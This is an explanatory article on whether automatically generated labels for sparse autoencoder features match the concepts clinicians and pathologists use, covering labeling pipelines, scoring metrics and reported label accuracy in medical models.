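# Do automatically labeled model features match the concepts practitioners use?

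## Features, labels and the concepts practitioners work with

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. A neural network turns an input, such as a hospital note or an image of tissue, into long lists of numbers, one layer after another, until it reaches an output. Researchers call these numbers activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. A layer of a fairly small language model has around four thousand neurons, and in most cases nobody can tell what a neuron stands for by looking at it.

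Since about 2023, many researchers have tried to make a model's activations easier to interpret by using a second, much simpler network to rewrite them as a larger set of units, called features. A language model then writes a short description of each feature. A doctor could then read a list of phrases like "acute kidney injury" instead of thousands of numbers. But the phrase only helps if the feature is active on roughly the patients whom a kidney specialist would describe that way, and the method doesn't guarantee that.

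### Why one neuron seldom stands for one idea

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The model has a built-in way of showing which words count most towards each code, and for "postoperative wound infection" it highlighted the seemingly irrelevant word "and". The numbers a language model uses to represent a word also carry meaning from the words around it. When Wu and colleagues broke down the numbers for "and", they found a component for the failure of a wound to heal, so the same neurons represented both the conjunction and the surgical complication.

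A toy example shows how a network can represent more ideas than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for up and down and one for left and right, and must represent three ideas: wound infection, depression and pregnancy. It can give each idea a direction, like clock hands at twelve, four and eight. The up-down neuron then reads 1 for wound infection and −0.5 for both depression and pregnancy. Neither neuron corresponds to a single idea, but the two readings together identify whichever idea is present. This method fails when several ideas are present at once (depression plus pregnancy gives the exact opposite of wound infection), so it is useful only when most ideas are absent most of the time.

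Researchers call this packing "superposition", and they call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things "polysemantic". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed superposition in very small networks, whose neurons went from having one meaning to several as the ideas became rarer in the data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found neurons in real language models that respond to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. It argued that if a layer responds to far more things than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. *Glyph* (2026) describes the individual dimensions of clinical models as mixtures of unrelated clinical concepts. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some neurons have a single meaning and can be in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

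### Sparse autoencoders, automated labels and concept activation vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations $x$, produces a longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the version that has become common:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}))$$

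$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The upper formula is the encoder. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The lower formula is the decoder, which adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the matrix, directions and offsets to minimize the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Other versions replace TopK with a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ added to the error. The penalty grows with the total activity of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero.

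The number of features varies a lot between SAEs. The SAE in *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) turns 4,096 neurons of the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 65,536 features. The one in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) was trained on a model for tissue images and has 2,048 features. About 48 of them are active on any one small square of tissue.

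Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from a few features, and nothing in that objective refers to medicine. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of a particular set of concepts as a separate result that needs its own test. SAEs also only partly separate concepts that share neurons in the original model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that grammatical categories shared about 38% of their most active neurons in the original model and still shared about 18% in the SAE.

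Most SAEs have far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use another language model. That model receives passages on which a feature is active and passages on which it is not, and it proposes a short phrase, the automated label, for what sets them apart. One of Shen's labels is "histological or cytological confirmation of cancer"; a second language model then checked each label against passages that were not used to write it. A label is a guess from a sample of passages, whether a model or a person writes it. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". These are different diagnoses, because heart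 muscle has died only in the first.

A concept activation vector (CAV) starts with a concept instead of a model feature. A person collects examples of the concept, such as image patches with a certain kind of gland, and examples without it. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets. Because the person fixes the meaning in advance, a CAV needs no label, but it can only cover concepts that somebody thought to look for.

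### What a working concept is

Shen reserves the word "concepts" for features whose labels pass the check, and many other papers use the word in a similar way. Using the word this way assumes that these features match practitioners' concepts, but a feature with a well-tested label may still correspond to nothing a practitioner has in mind. A working concept is a category that practitioners use when they judge a case and act on it, whether or not it appears in an official vocabulary.

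Pathologists, for example, grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, on a scale of Gleason patterns from 3 to 5. Cribriform, or sieve-like, glands are one form of pattern 4. The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) defines the cribriform pattern as a continuous sheet of malignant cells with several holes, easily visible at low magnification, and no supporting tissue or mucus between the glands. The pattern is associated with spread of the cancer and death, and *Current grading of prostate cancer* reports that both ISUP and the World Health Organization want pathologists to mention it whenever they see it.

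The dictionary sense of "cribriform", sieve-like, is much broader than the textbook definition. *Cribriform Patterned Lesions in the Prostate Gland with Emphasis on Differential Diagnosis* explains that normal glands, harmless overgrowths and premalignant lesions can all look like sieves. A feature that is active on every sieve-like gland would therefore match the dictionary sense but mislead a pathologist. The textbook definition also omits size, which pathologists care about. Large cribriform glands seem to go with the most aggressive cancers, but *Analysis of separate training and validation radical prostatectomy cohorts* found that some authors count a gland as large if it has 12 or more holes, some if it exceeds an average benign gland, and some only if it is at least twice that size. Sources also differ on how well pathologists agree about the cribriform pattern. *Three-dimensional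 analysis reveals two major architectural subgroups of prostate cancer growth patterns* calls agreement excellent, with doubt only at the border between two neighbouring patterns, while Zafeiriou and colleagues list the pattern among the points on which experts often differ.

Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too poorly to supply the organs with enough blood, is less clearly defined. *Short-Term Percutaneous Mechanical Circulatory Support in Acute Coronary Syndrome with Cardiogenic Shock* describes two consensus definitions. The one for clinical practice requires a heart disorder and signs that the tissues lack blood. The one for trials also requires a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg for at least 30 minutes, or the need for drugs or devices to keep it above that level. Some patients' blood vessels constrict enough to maintain their blood pressure even though their organs lack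 blood, and *Learning from cardiogenic shock deaths* points out that most trials have overlooked these patients.

*National Practice Patterns of VA ECMO and Left Ventricular Mechanical Unloading* asked 78 practitioners which criteria they use. Only 19 gave the criteria of the best-known trial, while 35 said their criteria vary by case. Of those 35, 20 look for shock that gets worse despite the best available treatment. This is a judgment about how the patient is responding over hours, which no single measurement can capture.

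Hospital databases record cardiogenic shock as a billing code, which differs from both the trial and bedside definitions. In *Positive predictive value of International Classification of Diseases, 10th revision, diagnosis codes*, Lauridsen, Gammelager and colleagues (2015) reviewed the charts of Danish patients with the code and confirmed the diagnosis in 43 of 46. The code is therefore usually right when present, but its absence is much less informative, since the Canadian studies they cite found that only about 60% of patients with shock after a heart attack had received it. The chart review relied largely on blood pressure, so the 43 of 46 measures agreement with something close to the trial definition and may be little evidence of agreement with the bedside one.

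This matters for models because they often learn from codes. The model in *Early Prediction of Cardiogenic Shock Using Machine Learning* learned from billing codes combined with treatment records. The paper acknowledges that cold hands and feet, confusion and hourly urine output were not readily available in the records. If the findings a doctor relies on never reach a model, I would not expect unmixing to produce features for them.

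### Label accuracy, concept match and use by the model

People who ask whether a feature "really means" cardiogenic shock may be asking about the label, the patients or the model, and the answers can differ for the same feature.

Label accuracy is how well a label predicts when its feature is active. Concept match is how closely the cases that activate the feature correspond to the cases practitioners would group together. The two can differ. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on models that predict outcomes in intensive care, had a language model write the labels, and asked four experienced clinicians to rate 30 of them. Some of the low-rated labels named a specific cause, such as "Cardiogenic Shock", when the measurements behind the feature were not enough to distinguish one type of shock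 from another.

If somebody changes the label to "shock of any type", the label may become accurate, but the feature still groups together patients with a failing heart, who may do badly with a lot of extra fluid, and patients with severe blood loss, who need the lost blood replaced. Rewriting labels can make them as accurate as one likes without improving concept match. A feature may also pick out exactly the right patients under a vague or wrong label.

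Researchers have studied concept match less than label accuracy. Klotz and Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, argue that evaluations of SAEs for images largely rely on proxy measures or on people looking at examples, and seldom measure the correspondence with human concepts directly. Their method allows several features to match one concept together, which is sensible because an SAE's features need not divide a subject the way a profession's concepts do.

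Even when a feature matches its label, the model may not use it as the label suggests. A feature can track depression perfectly in hospital notes while the model bases its diagnosis codes on something else. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the feature and seeing how the output changes. Wu and colleagues subtract the feature's contribution from the activations, $\tilde{x} = x - f_i h_i$, where $f_i$ is the feature's activity and $h_i$ its direction. If a "depression" feature does what its label suggests, removing it should lower the probability of codes for depressive disorders and hardly change the probability of a wound infection code.

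Ablation can mislead in both directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that removing a feature a model uses can change nothing, because the model may have another route to the same answer. They also discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until then, so the edit revealed little about how the model normally works. They distinguish the claims that a description is right, that a feature is useful for some task, and that the model relies on the feature, and they call for different evidence for each.

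### The measures

Most of the evidence comes from comparing two sets of yes-or-no judgments. Suppose experts read 1,000 passages from clinical trial documents and mark the 100 that mention pregnancy. A feature is active on 80 passages, including 60 that the experts marked.

| | Experts marked pregnancy | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 |
| Feature not active | 40 | 880 |

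Precision is the share of the feature's active passages that the experts also marked, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the passages the experts marked on which the feature is active, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. (Medical papers call precision the positive predictive value and recall the sensitivity, so the Danish code for cardiogenic shock had a precision of 0.93.) F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low, and here it is 0.67.

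The same calculation measures label accuracy if a language model that sees only the label replaces the experts and guesses where the feature is active. A high F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was computed from the experts' judgments or the model's guesses.

Unlike F1, the Matthews correlation includes the 880 passages that neither side marked. It is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of yes and no, and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance-level agreement. In the example it is 0.64. If the collection had only 200 passages and the other counts stayed the same, F1 would still be 0.67, but the Matthews correlation would drop to 0.41 because the 20 false alarms would come from 100 unmarked passages instead of 900.

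AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a feature is more active on a randomly chosen passage with the concept than on a randomly chosen passage without it. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Because AUROC compares how strongly the feature is active, it needs no cut-off. When the concept is rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the passages the feature is active on lack the concept. For example, if 10 passages in 10,000 mention pregnancy, and a feature is active on 9 of them and on 5% of the others, its AUROC will probably be above 0.9, but about 500 of the 509 passages it is active on don't mention pregnancy.

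Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would give. The formula is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater made the same number of marks as before but placed them at random. In the pregnancy example, the feature and the experts agree on 94% of passages and chance would give 83.6%, so kappa is 0.63. Researchers mostly use kappa to compare experts with each other, since it would be unreasonable to expect a feature to match experts much better than they match each other. In *Reliability of whole mount radical prostatectomy histopathology as the ground truth*, two pathologists marked 74 slides and reached a kappa of 0.70 on a category that combined cribriform growth with a related form of cancer.

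The same two pathologists had a kappa of zero on Gleason pattern 5. One had marked it on a single slide and the other on two, so they agreed on at least 71 of the 74 slides, but chance alone predicts nearly perfect agreement on a category that rare. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, had the same problem when three clinicians rated the replies. Their kappa for whether a reply moralized was only 0.206. *DistressBench* warns against concluding that the category is too vague to use. It also reports Gwet's AC1, which it describes as more faithful than kappa when a category is very common or very rare.

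## How an automated label is written and scored

In a 2024 blog post on automated labeling, the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A labeling pipeline has to infer this pattern from examples and then check its label without access to the right answer.

### From active passages to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that later studies adapted. It runs the model over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and records where each feature is active. The choice of text limits which features can be labeled. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active on this text, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature for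 a rare disease may therefore look dead only because the sample hardly mentions the disease.

For each feature that is active often enough, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and marks where the feature is active and how strongly. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then describes the pattern. For the "stop" feature, the passages would look like "please don't stop there" and "the rain won't stop". Labeling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars.

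Paulo and colleagues expect to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. For example, some practitioners look for shock that gets worse despite the best treatment before they call it cardiogenic, and 32 tokens of a hospital note would rarely show that.

The label also depends on which active passages the labeler sees. If the 40 strongest all contain "don't stop", the label will leave out "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations were concise and specific but fitted the weaker activations poorly, and they scored lower on average than labels written from a sample of the whole range. But sampling the whole range can produce labels too broad to mean much. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also say that automated labels tend to be too broad and ignore that one feature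 may have several meanings.

For images, the best range of activations to show the labeler depends on the subject. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared labeling strategies on computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancers, and satellite images. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, wrote the labels and then used each one to predict which other images activated the feature. For the faces, F1 rose from 0.59 when the labeler saw all but the weakest tenth of activations to 0.65 when it saw only the strongest fifth. For the cancer images, F1 peaked at 0.70 with the weakest 40% left out and fell to 0.64 when the labeler saw only the most extreme images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this drop to outliers. For example, a feature for pale staining may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but don't show what the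 feature usually responds to.

The labeler in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is given only active passages, so it has no evidence that "the bus stop" leaves the feature inactive. Meissen and colleagues tried adding inactive images for contrast. For the faces, this raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.66, and to 0.67 when they used an image generator to make pairs of faces that differed only in the feature. That works because glasses can be removed from a face without changing the rest. It is much less clear what a slide of densely packed cells should look like without them, and for the cancer images the generated pairs lowered F1 from 0.68 with no contrast images to 0.61.

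### Where the words come from

Labels in a specialist field need specialist words. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) took them from radiologists' reports. Their system, SAE-Rad, was an early medical use of SAEs and had 49,152 features trained on a chest X-ray model. They used a public collection of X-rays paired with reports. For each feature, they gave a language model the reports for the X-rays on which the feature was most active, and the model condensed them into a description. The labels covered findings such as a curved spine, fluid around one lung, and a pacemaker.

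Writing labels from radiology reports puts them in radiologists' own vocabulary. But a report covers the whole image. If most patients with a pacemaker also have an enlarged heart, their reports will mention both and won't show which one the feature responds to. The labeler also can't name anything that radiologists don't write down. Abdulaal and colleagues suspect this is why very fine-grained features are hard to describe.

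SAE-Rad's labels were scored together, through the reports they produced. A language model combined the labels of the features active on a new X-ray into a full report, which was compared with the radiologist's. SAE-Rad scored 37.2 out of 100 for factual agreement, about level with an existing system built for X-rays (36.9). A radiologist who reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports found that SAE-Rad made errors of significant clinical impact at almost half the rate of the other systems. Many of the labels must therefore have been roughly right, but a wrong label on a rarely active feature would hardly affect these results.

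Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, had CT and MRI scans without reports, so they used MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, to write the labels. For each feature, the model was given five images, chosen to be as varied as possible from the 20 that activated the feature most, along with recorded details such as scan type, body region and patient demographics. The labels describe the same kinds of details, so it is hard to tell how much of a label came from the images and how much from the recorded details. The collection also excludes diseased cases, so the labels are unlikely to cover the abnormalities a radiologist looks for.

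A general-purpose model can also supply medical words. GPT-4.1's labels for the cancer images included "High nuclear density" and "Blurred tissue architecture". Both were very accurate, with an F1 of 0.95, but the second describes a defect in the images rather than anything a pathologist would diagnose.

### Testing the label on new inputs

In most tests a second language model, the judge, has to predict from the label alone when the feature is active.

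In detection, the judge reads the label and a mix of new passages, then predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activity, and 100 inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop". Given the label "the word 'stop'", the judge would find all the active passages but also pick "the next stop is ours", so recall would be high and precision low. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", it would make few false picks but miss every "won't stop".

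A variant called fuzzing highlights particular words in each passage, and the judge decides whether the highlighting is in the right place. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

In simulation, an older method, the judge predicts how active the feature is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. EleutherAI considers it biased towards recall, because a judge that marked every "stop" in every passage would still get a high correlation. Simulation also costs more than detection. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs at least $3,600 by simulation and about $590 by detection.

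Generation scoring reverses the test by having a language model write passages from the label, then checking whether the feature is active on them. If a feature responds to "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", the too-narrow label "'stop' after 'don't'" would still get full marks, because every passage written from it would activate the feature. Broad labels do badly on this test. When EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 labels, a significant fraction of the labels produced passages that did not activate the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used an easier version, with five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passes if average activity is higher on the first five, so one passage that activates the feature can be enough.

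Wesp and colleagues tested labels with multiple choice. They gave a separate run of MedGemma a feature's images and five labels, the feature's own and four from other features. It ranked the right label first for 83 of 100 features from a general image model and 70 of 100 from a biomedical one, where guessing would give 20. These are good results, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong labels were chosen at random. If one label mentions the abdomen and the others mention knees and skulls, recognizing the body part is enough. The test also used the same images that the label was written from, so it can't show whether the label holds for other images. Any mistake MedGemma tends to make in reading a scan could affect both the label and the score. The 100 features were also the ones whose images had the most consistent set of organs. Wesp and colleagues call their evidence proxy-based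 and name expert evaluation as a key next step.

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, which is decent but leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts wrote labels using a full set of inspection tools, and their labels scored worse than the standard pipeline's. The lower scores may reflect the tests as much as the experts. EleutherAI had already noted that people don't write labels to maximize detection and fuzzing scores, and that labels people find good might need a different kind of score.

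A low score is ambiguous too. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that these methods mix up the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature, so a clear feature may score low because its label is bad.

### Vague labels and rare features

Suppose a feature in a model of hospital notes is active on mentions of wound infection, and the labeler calls it "medical text". The test has 100 active and 100 inactive passages, all from hospital notes, so the judge says yes every time. It finds all 100 active passages, for a recall of 1, and half of its picks are right, for a precision of 0.5:

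$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The label is useless, but 0.67 looks respectable. A label that led the judge to 55 of the active passages and only 14 of the inactive ones would carry real information, and its F1 would be slightly lower, at 0.65. Accuracy would separate them, with 50% for the vague label and about 70% for the better one. (The F1 scores of Meissen and colleagues appear to be averages of one F1 for active images and one for inactive images. An always-yes judge would get 0.33 on that scale, so their figures are not comparable with the 0.67 here.)

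The other problem is that real inputs are far from evenly split between active and inactive. Suppose a judge using a label picks 90% of the active inputs and 10% of the inactive ones.

| | Balanced test | Feature active on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Active inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Inactive inputs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Active inputs the judge picks | 90 | 90 |
| Inactive inputs the judge picks | 10 | 990 |
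| Precision | 90 of 100, or 90% | 90 of 1,080, or about 8% |

When the feature is active on 1% of inputs, the same label fits about eleven inactive inputs for every active one. Many features are far rarer. According to Paulo and colleagues, a language model feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, and at that rate the label's precision would be under 0.1%.

Checking a label only against inputs on which the feature is active can hide that the label is too broad. The label may fit nine out of ten of those inputs, but the check doesn't show how many other inputs it would fit equally well. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out a related problem with studies that ask members of the public to check labels, which typically show them only the inputs on which the feature is most active.

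A small test can't rule the problem out either. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, a judge using its label can wrongly pick at most about one inactive input in a thousand for precision to reach 90%. If the judge makes no false picks among 100 inactive inputs, the true rate of false picks could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of about 23%.

Harder negatives would help, because random passages seldom contain "stop" and the label "the word 'stop'" would look nearly perfect against them. EleutherAI proposed testing labels on passages that activate similar features, meaning features whose directions in the model are close together, but it left its first results out of its main findings because they were too preliminary. Similarly, a clinical test of the label "cardiogenic shock" could use patients in septic shock as negatives, since most random patients are not in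 shock.

Contrast images that resemble the active ones seem to be less useful for writing labels. When Meissen and colleagues gave the labeler real images of this kind, F1 on the cancer images was about 0.64, compared with 0.68 for random contrast images. They conclude that real images that differ only in the wanted concept are rare.

Even a well-designed detection test can reward a wrong label if the wrong concept usually appears together with the right one. Suppose a chest X-ray feature responds to chest drains, and the labeler calls it "collapsed lung". Doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often appear together. Let $\phi$ be the F1 of the feature against the concept it really tracks, and let $c$ be the share of images with either concept that also have the other. Meissen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the wrong label's score is

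$$F_1 \approx c \cdot \phi$$

With $\phi = 0.95$ and $c = 0.8$, the score is 0.76. A correct label on a feature that tracks collapsed lungs only moderately well, with $\phi = 0.76$, would get the same score, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the score alone. The difference matters a lot to a radiologist, because a patient with a drain is already being treated.

Automated labels can score nearly as well on average as the true names even when some of them describe a different concept. Meissen and colleagues trained classifiers to find the directions for 14 labeled attributes of faces, then ran the labeling pipeline on those directions as if the attributes were unknown. The pipeline's labels had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the true names, but it labeled "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" and "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick".

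### How much the score depends on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models, and repeated the scoring while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. For each change they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that a feature always gets the same score, and they treat anything under 0.5 as poor.

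Detection was the most stable of the four scores. Its stability was 0.75 for one language model and 0.85 for the other when the model that wrote the labels changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when only the random sample of active passages changed. The averages barely show this instability. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while the scores of individual features moved up and down. The ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

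This may be partly because many features have similar scores, so small changes are enough to reorder them. Either way, an average over hundreds of features is fairly trustworthy, but a list of a model's best-labeled features, which researchers would naturally show a clinician, may depend a lot on chance. Comparisons between SAEs are also shaky, because the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did.

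Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried, even rewording the label. But in Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing was the score that agreed best with human raters. Both findings can hold, because Paulo and colleagues compared scores across labels in one fixed set-up, while van der Ben and colleagues varied the set-up.

### What the feature does to the output

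All of these labels describe when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026) note in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label covers only the feature's encoder weights, while the decoder weights, which set what the feature adds to the model's activations, can represent something quite different.

EleutherAI found a feature in a small language model that was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. When active, the feature makes words like "she", "her" and "herself" more likely to come next, which no collection of active passages would have made obvious. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these two observations suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

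Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer two ways to write labels from the output side. One takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The tokens with the highest and lowest scores in $w$ are the ones the feature promotes and suppresses most, and a language model writes a label from them. This method needs one matrix multiplication and no passages. The other method sets the feature to a high value while the model being studied processes random text, and collects the tokens whose scores change most.

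One way to test a label is to raise the feature's activity while the model writes text, do the same with two random features, and have a judge pick which of the three sets of text matches the label. In one group of SAEs, the judge chose correctly about 49% of the time with labels based on inputs, and about 56% and 55% of the time with labels from the two output-based methods. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The input-based labels were generally better at predicting when the feature is active. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

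They also read the input-based and output-based labels side by side for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 they had no clear relation.

Paulo and colleagues propose a similar test, intervention scoring, which measures how much more easily a model can guess a feature's label after reading text generated with that feature amplified. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. The common practice of discarding SAE features whose input labels score badly may therefore remove some that clearly affect the output.

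Liu and Deng don't use a language model to write or score labels. They find the words that activate a feature by comparing its encoder weights with the studied model's representations of input tokens, and the words it promotes by comparing its decoder weights with the representations of output tokens. They count a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens are alike in spelling and in the model's representation, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. By the output comparison, about a quarter of features in two versions of Gemma 2 pass. That share depends on cut-offs they chose, but an ablation test gives solid evidence that the features that pass do what their tokens suggest. In 88% to 100% of pairs, setting such a feature to zero changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did.

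These methods would only partly transfer to medicine. They produce lists of tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily describe anything the vocabulary doesn't express. For a model that assigns diagnosis codes, researchers could instead measure how much removing a feature changes each code's probability. An image model of the kind used for X-rays or tissue slides has no output words to compare with. Abdulaal and colleagues got around this by training an image generator on the X-ray model's activations. When they raised or lowered the features labeled as a pacemaker and an enlarged heart, the generator added or removed these in the picture. They report this for two of the 49,152 features. The result shows what those features contribute to the model's representation of an X-ray, but a diagnosis based on that representation may not use them.

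## How often automated labels are wrong

Published success rates for automated labels range from under 2% to about half, and much of that spread comes from how each study defined success. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) labeled the features of MAIRA-2, which drafts chest X-ray reports. Shen tested labels for features active on clinical trial documents. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had three interpretability researchers judge the labels for Gemma-2-9b, a general language model.

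| | Bouzid and colleagues | Shen | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 16,384 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Features with a label | 16,299 | 11,082 | 16,384 |
| What counted as success | A judge using the label gets an F1 above 0.75 on 200 examples | A judge using the label sorts 12 passages with at most one error, or two of the same kind | A researcher is satisfied, or a classifier trained on that researcher's judgments predicts it |
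| Share of successes | 1.8% | 16% | 45–51% |

The success rate also depends on which features are counted. Shen named a feature only if it was active on at least 30 trial passages and on no more than a quarter of all trial passages, which left out about 54,000 of the 65,536. The 1,772 features whose names passed make up 2.7% of the whole SAE. That is too harsh as a success rate, since many of the unnamed features probably concern things that trial documents never mention, but it is the chance that a feature picked at random from this SAE has a name that passed.

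### Labels that score no better than guessing

For each MAIRA-2 feature, GPT-4o wrote a label from 50 examples, half of them active, and then used the label to predict which of 200 other examples activated the feature. The active examples came from the top tenth of activations for writing the label and the top fifth for testing it, so the test left out the weak activations that labels usually fit worst. Even so, 7,500 features (46%) got an F1 below 0.5, the score expected from tossing a coin. Only 288 features scored above 0.75, which isn't a very demanding threshold, since always answering yes would score 0.67.

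MAIRA-2 takes X-rays and text as input, but GPT-4o, which labeled its features, was given only the text. Bouzid and colleagues left out the images because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret chest X-rays. If a feature responds to a shadow that the text doesn't mention, GPT-4o had no evidence of the shadow to use in its label. It is hard to say how many features this affected. The SAE was trained mostly on text positions, with a single position representing each X-ray.

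Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the labels tended to be too broad. Most low-scoring labels describe radiology reporting in general, such as "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit a large share of all reports. Others sound clinical, such as "Enlargement of cardiac silhouette often with pulmonary vascular changes", which had an F1 of 0.43. Radiologists report this finding every day, so one reading the list would have no reason to distrust this label.

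Some of the labels that worked described something other than disease. One for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, and one for reports that use the word "however" to flag a possible problem scored 0.93. Bouzid and colleagues say it's hard to tell whether 1.8% is low for an SAE, because most earlier studies scored only a subset of their features.

Shen's names had a median F1 of 0.60, so at least half of them also did worse than answering yes for every passage. But 29% reached an F1 of 0.70, which looks far better than MAIRA-2's 1.8% above 0.75. Some of this gap comes from test size. A judge tossing a coin would reach 0.70 about one time in ten with six active and six inactive passages, but almost never with 200 examples.

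### Names that pass once

In Shen's test, one language model read six passages that activated a feature and six that didn't, then proposed two names for the feature. Another model used each name to sort twelve new passages into active and inactive, and Shen kept the name that did better. That name passed if its Matthews correlation was at least 0.7, which allows one misclassified passage, or two if both are false positives or both are false negatives.

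A judge guessing at random would pass a given name about 1% of the time, so with two names per feature, about 230 of the 11,082 features would pass even if every name were useless. The test also rejects decent names. A name that let the judge sort 85% of passages correctly would still fail about 42% of the time. The 16% pass rate is therefore rough and could be too high or too low. Of the 1,772 names that passed, 181 had no errors and 1,004 had two.

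A later experiment by Shen better shows how well a pass holds up. To predict whether a trial would finish or stop early, Shen picked 162 features that had already passed. Shen then wrote new names for them, chose the better name for each on a second set of trials, and tested it on a third set with ten active and ten inactive passages. Only 46% passed. Some of the others had presumably passed by luck the first time or got a worse name the second time.

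Shen ran the same procedure on the model's neurons and on random activation directions, which no training has tied to a concept.

| Names that passed, trial completion | Strongest activations only | Weak activations included |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

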